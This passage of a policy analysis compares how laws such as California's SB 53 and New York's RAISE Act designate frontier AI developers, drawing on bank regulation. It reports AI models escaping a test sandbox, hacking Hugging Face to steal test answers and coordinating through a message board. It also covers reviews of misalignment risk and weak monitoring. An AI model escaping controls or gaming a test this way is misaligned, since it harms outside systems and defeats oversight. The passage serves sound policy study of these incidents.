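Reports about OpenAI in 2026 show how much the accounting method can change a company's revenue figure. In September the press widely put OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, at $70 billion. Axios (2026) corrected this to about $50 billion in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as the rival developer Anthropic does. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the $500 million threshold, so the choice of method doesn't affect OpenAI's legal status, but it could matter to a company with revenue close to the threshold.

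A developer's annual revenue is harder to understate than a bank's balance sheet on a single day. A bank can shed derivatives for the last week of December, but a developer that stopped selling for a week would reduce its annual revenue by only about 2%. It could also delay some invoices until January, which would lower one year's figure and raise the next.

The bigger weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that raises $5 billion, trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and sells nothing is not a large frontier developer, so it does not have to publish a safety framework. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows from nothing to $3 billion in sales during 2027 does not face the heavier duties until January 2028.

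New York's original bill would have covered such a start-up, because it defined a large developer by how much it had spent on compute. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A revenue test is partly meant to spare small companies, but this start-up is small only in its sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test would cover it if its planned research budget for the year was large enough.

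### Possible and observed avoidance

These ways around the tests are possibilities drawn from the wording of the laws or from scenarios in policy papers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for instance, describe what developers might do with their accounts. A small, efficient model is not evidence of avoidance, since there are good commercial reasons to build one.

Avoidance would also be hard to observe. SB 53 requires developers to publish each new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. A company that deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would look the same from outside as one that had run out of money or chips. Researchers could detect banks bunching below $10 billion in assets because there are hundreds of banks and they publish their assets every quarter. No such study is possible with perhaps ten frontier developers and no public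 compute figures.

The documented changes in coverage happened before the laws took effect. Legislators removed the capability test from SB 1047 after outside objections, and New York dropped its rule on distilled models and its spending test when it moved closer to California's law. These changes may have been reasonable ways to make the laws clearer and more alike, but they exempted more companies than a training plan designed to avoid the tests probably would, without any company having to change what it was doing.

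Leading developers currently have little reason to avoid the state laws. When California passed SB 53, its Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Penalties under SB 53 are at most $1 million per violation. New York's amendment cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Training a weaker model to escape the laws would cost a leading company far more than complying.

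The incentive to avoid coverage is stronger for a developer that would only just cross the threshold. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^25 uses about 6% less compute and probably makes little difference to the model. A bank that stops at $9.9 billion in assets does so for the same reason, and in both cases the reasoning applies only to firms close to the threshold.

Heavier duties would give more companies a reason to avoid meeting the tests for coverage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations, not yet law, for compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successor. A company facing a possible shutdown order would have much more to gain from staying below 10^26 FLOP than one facing a duty to publish yearly.

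The same recommendations include baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, so a company could not avoid them by training a smaller model. Any stricter rules for the most powerful models would still need a test to identify those models.

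## What covered AI developers have done so far, and which lessons carry over

The EU's duties on developers of the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's began on 1 January 2026. Since then, developers have published longer reports on risk and let more outsiders examine their work. But most of these steps were voluntary, and some started before the duties did, so designation caused less of the change than one would infer from the dates.

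### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Anthropic published a pilot report on the dangers of its own models about a month after California's Governor signed SB 53 and two months before the law took effect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for duties that the company might later set itself. Its researchers judged it very unlikely, though not impossible, that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the same day. Anthropic may have been preparing for SB 53, but it gave its own policy as the reason for the report.

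In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed it by the time the duties began. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signature is weak evidence of safer behaviour, because Meta still had the same duties after refusing and only had to prove compliance in another way.

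Developers have also loosened some commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also said Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

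SB 53 may have encouraged Anthropic to write a separate framework. A company that can be fined for breaking its published promises has a reason to put fewer of them in the document the law covers. Anthropic also kept its main policy, so the effect on its conduct is unclear.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about whether OpenAI's own safety rules were clear. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little of companies, since each can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law.

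The best example of a developer changing its work because of a safety threshold came in August 2026. OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, but the company might have paused anyway, because it had a framework before the law and had just disclosed a serious security failure.

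### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer than the pilot. It argues claim by claim that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Claude, the company's own AI, reviews that argument in the same report.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples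 that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. The one reason it found convincing becomes weaker with each more capable model.

The other dispute was about automated AI research, for which Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report. METR noted that surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible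 that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gives any company reasons to disclose risks.

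METR had far more access in November than in October, but readers could check less of what it found. In October Anthropic had the right to veto the review and removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, for fear of helping other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions were important.

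These reviews, none of which SB 53 required, cover one company, and a company that invites reviewers may write better reports than one that does not. A regulator that counted published risk reports would have recorded full compliance and missed every weakness METR found.

### Incidents that the law did not cover

In June and July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The researchers had turned off the filters that block hacking in released products and confined the models to an environment without internet access, but the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online. About 1,200 AI agents communicated through a message board they found, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped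 the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

A state official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in July why it might not, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a reportable incident. Three require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials would often need a detailed account from the company to determine whether it had to report an incident.

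OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. On 30 July, Anthropic also volunteered that its Claude models had got into real outside systems during three security tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and these included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

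Anthropic has since changed its practices, following an embarrassing discovery rather than a legal order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Companies file the reports confidentially with Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain their contents through a public records request, and that the office will publish its first summary in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The Attorney General has announced an investigation into the OpenAI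 hack, but there appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

### Letting outsiders in

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment as a pilot. SB 53 was already in force but did not require it.

OpenAI also invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that the groups could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. Both also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits excluded most of the questions that a bank supervisor would have asked first.

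Access then became more regular. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

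No California law requires developers to admit auditors. One new law creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers, and another sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Governor ordered officials on 18 September to draft recommendations on compulsory verification, but Amodei had already promised to embed outside evaluators. Developers may have acted early because they expected a rule, as some utilities may have done before NIS2. They were also responding to the summer's incidents, so the timing does not show whether the prospect of a rule influenced them.

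### Reporting dates and continuous access

Banks can shed derivatives in December and rebuild them in January, so averaging a bank's figures over the year removes the benefit of doing so. Averaging would do little to improve the tests that decide which AI developers the laws cover. Training compute only accumulates, so a developer cannot lower it for a reporting date, and the revenue test already uses a full year.

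Averaging is more relevant to safety assessments, since a developer that assesses models only at release chooses both the date and the model assessed. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for finding misalignment. One of the models involved in OpenAI's hack was unreleased, so assessing models only at release would not have covered it.

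A periodic report can miss risks that arise after its reporting date. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and a company reviewed this way could start its riskiest experiment the next day. Some European banks withdrew from lending markets at each quarter-end because their balance sheets were measured then. Measuring a daily average makes this harder for banks, and the closest equivalent for AI developers is an assessor who can look at any time.

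### Scores and official judgement

The G-SIB score combines thirteen indicators and supervisors can override it, which makes avoidance harder. Even so, banks near a surcharge threshold still shed enough derivatives to lower their surcharge. The method also needs many large banks whose size changes slowly, because each bank's score is based on its share of a total.

A score for AI developers would work better with fixed reference values than with each firm's share of the total, although somebody would have to keep those values up to date. Frontier AI has perhaps ten developers, and their figures change quickly. If ten developers used equal amounts of compute and one increased its use fivefold, its share would rise from 10% to 36%, while each rival's would fall from 10% to 7%. The rivals' scores would fall by 29% even though their own compute use had not changed. Among 75 equal banks, the same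 change would lower the others' scores by only 5%.

Toner and Fist reported on 2023 workshops that considered using other measures alongside compute, such as test results, development cost and how widely people use a model. They compared tight compute limits with the US rule on reporting transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. They thought no alternative was perfect alone but a combination might work.

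Designation by judgement also depends on officials being willing to use it. The EU can designate a model below its compute threshold, much as British regulators could designate an essential operator below theirs. But the US Financial Stability Oversight Council has barely used its power to designate non-banks for a decade.

### A developer near the threshold

Suppose a hypothetical developer plans to train a model with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a test like California's, it becomes a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases the model and report serious incidents. If it cuts the run by 8%, to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it has neither duty, its model is nearly as capable, and it spends less on chips.

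If the law instead used a score averaging four indicators, a developer with 100 points or more would normally be covered. Officials would review every case between 85 and 115, however, and could decide either way.

| Indicator | Value worth 100 points | The developer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training in a year | 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 140 |
| Spending on AI research in a year | $1 billion | $900 million | 90 |
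| Dangerous tasks completed in outside tests | 50% | 60% | 120 |
| Monthly users | 50 million | 30 million | 60 |

The average is 102.5 points. The developer's compute for the year is higher than for the single run because it also trains smaller models and runs experiments. Cutting the run by 8% lowers the developer's yearly compute to 1.31 × 10^26 FLOP and its score to 100.25, so it remains covered. A slightly larger cut would bring the score below 100, but officials could still designate the developer. Getting below 85 through compute alone would require cutting the yearly total by more than half, which would be a real change in the developer's business.

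The score also has drawbacks. A developer can predict its compute before training but learns the test results only afterwards, so it may not know in time which duties apply. Officials need staff who understand the evidence, and a developer can challenge their decision in court. For a duty to publish a short report, the simple threshold is probably good enough, because it matters little if a few developers escape that duty. The case for a score is stronger if designation brings a risk of emergency shutdown.

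A second hypothetical developer shows a weakness in the averaging. It distils a small model that completes 65% of the dangerous tasks, which is worth 130 points. But it uses only 10^25 FLOP (10 points), spends $150 million (15 points) and has 2.5 million users (5 points). Its average is 40 points, too low for officials even to review it, and it also falls below the single compute threshold.

Averaging measures such as size and complexity suits banks because a small, complex bank does less damage if it fails than a large, complex one. But an AI model that could help someone build a weapon may be dangerous even with one user. An AI score would therefore need a rule that a very high result on tests of dangerous abilities is enough by itself to trigger a review. Outside testers would have to run those tests, since a developer testing its own models would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

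### Smaller steps and moving thresholds

US banks clustered less below $50 billion in assets once regulators removed the heavier duties that began there, so raising duties in smaller steps should reduce avoidance if regulators can divide them that way. A capital surcharge is easy to divide because it can rise from 1% to 1.5%.

Only some AI duties can be scaled as a developer grows. A law could require more frequent reports, deeper testing or more embedded assessors, but a company either can or cannot shut a model down in an emergency. The baseline standards that the Governor of California recommended would need no threshold, and a graded system could apply to the other duties.

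A rule can keep a threshold up to date when one index, such as inflation or population, tracks whatever is making the threshold wrong. The compute threshold increasingly covers ordinary models and misses efficient ones, so raising or lowering it would reduce one error and worsen the other.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that a federal body define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

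A definition that moves with the frontier keeps the list short, but it can drop a model that is still dangerous. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk, and consider the first definition more practical. For banks, the two approaches would give nearly the same result, because a bank that shrinks relative to the system also does less damage when it fails. But a model that can help make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Lawmakers could let the threshold for reporting duties rise with the frontier and keep a fixed threshold for duties that concern weapons.

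### Checking the count from outside

Disputes arose over Zalando's and Stripchat's user figures because the Commission had another figure to compare each with. An outside check works only if someone other than the firm has relevant data and the regulator also examines firms that report being below the threshold.

Frontier AI partly meets these conditions. Developers train their models on large clusters of advanced chips that few companies operate. Toner and Fist suggested that infrastructure providers could have to identify customers who use very large amounts of compute. A cloud company's billing records would be harder to dispute than an estimate of web traffic. This check would be less independent for the largest developers if they own their data centres, but they are far above the threshold. The smaller companies whose count is in doubt are more likely to rent.

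Toner and Fist warned that heavy duties on the owners of large computing clusters could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder to monitor. Outside records cannot settle which calculations count under the law, just as traffic data could not settle which of Stripchat's visitors counted.

### Supervisors with access

Evidence from banks suggests that closer supervision did more than the surcharge to change whom designated banks lent to. That depended on supervisors who could see a bank's records, had enough staff and could order changes. Silicon Valley Bank shows that access is not enough, since its supervisors found weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them.

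Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to play that role, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

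These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its access is still useful. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed. METR's reviewers also found weaknesses in a report that otherwise supported the company's conclusion. An embedded assessor can therefore help a developer and the public learn more, but only a public authority can force the developer to act on the findings.

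### Where banks are a poor guide

Equity absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, so it protects the public even when supervisors misjudge the bank's loans. AI has no agreed equivalent. Insurance could compensate people after a moderate accident, but it could not undo an epidemic. Regulators must rely on specific safeguards, such as security controls and monitoring, and each works only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. A good risk assessment therefore matters more for an AI developer than for a bank with plenty of capital.

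AI can also do harm before anyone buys it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, when they had fewer safeguards than the versions sold to customers. A law that applies only after release, like a platform rule based on user numbers, would take effect too late for this kind of accident. California's status is better because it applies from the start of training, but the state's incident rules still did not cover the attack.

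The largest developers are too far above any threshold to avoid it, so their behaviour depends more on what the duties require and who checks compliance. Supervisors benefit from having so few firms to cover. An office with 40 specialists could assign four to each of ten developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are closer to banks than to drug makers in one important respect. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They argue that a widely used AI system likewise needs continuous monitoring against new attacks. This supports designating the company and monitoring its work over time, even if the specific bank rules do not transfer.

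### What the label might be worth to a developer

Designation could bring benefits that reduce the incentive to avoid it. Customers may see "frontier developer" as a sign of quality, and New York's public list of large developers will make the status easy to advertise. A government might also prefer suppliers that already publish safety frameworks. Both effects are plausible, but there appears to be no evidence of either so far. If companies sought the status when they could easily avoid it, that would suggest they see such benefits.

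California's voluntary audits offer developers a more definite benefit. According to Moses, a court can treat such an audit as relevant, but not conclusive, when deciding whether a company is liable for harm. This rewards developers for being audited, which is a better incentive than rewarding them for being large.

Investors are unlikely to read the current label as a promise of rescue. The California and New York laws base it on compute and revenue, not on whether the economy could cope without the company, and states would struggle to save a company of OpenAI's size. Investors would be more likely to expect a rescue if the federal government designated developers as essential to the economy or to defence. But they could expect one for such a company without any list, as they probably did with the largest banks, so the label might add little. To limit this risk, lawmakers could base the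 designation on danger to the public and avoid saying that the company must survive.

### Objections to designating AI developers at all

Maldonado argues that the compute threshold has no strong technical basis. The US government chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, and no model on the market crossed it until xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk could soon pay for audits and reports that do nothing for safety. This is a good argument for revising the threshold but a weaker one against designation itself, because the duties are still light and the heavier ones apply only to large companies. The case against designation will become stronger if California adds heavier duties without changing the threshold.

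Another objection is that the laws only require what companies were already doing. Much of their conduct since January, including voluntary disclosures and outside reviews, supports this. But voluntary commitments can disappear, as Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's policy shows. The American Enterprise Institute defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is only partly convincing while developers can rewrite the frameworks the law holds them to.

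Some dangerous models will come from developers outside these laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models are already available to anyone, many of them developed overseas. Regulators cannot recall those models by designating developers. But Toner and Fist expected new capabilities to appear first in models that need enormous amounts of compute. If they are right, watching the largest developers would give governments some warning before similar capabilities spread, though cheaper training methods shorten that warning.

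Regulation can also protect the companies it targets. Toner and Fist mention the risk of powerful firms capturing the regulator, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 after opposing it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A large developer can afford compliance staff that a smaller rival cannot, and in simulations of the Dodd-Frank rules, the largest banks gained market share. Exempting small companies limits this effect but leaves mid-sized developers just above the threshold with the highest costs relative to their income.

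Others would leave the task to the federal government. Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing California's earlier bill, SB 1047, because federal regulation would be better. Arnold and Llerena agree that states often lack the expertise to handle threats to national security, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of information that companies report. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so abolishing the state regimes now would leave only voluntary disclosure.

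Finally, governments may act before they understand the danger and make bad rules permanent. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, accepts this risk but weighs it against the cost of waiting. It presents SB 53, under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning while public bodies verify it, as a way to produce evidence. So far, disclosure has gone further than verification. Outsiders checked developers' claims in 2026 mostly by invitation, and the company under review could limit what they examined or published.
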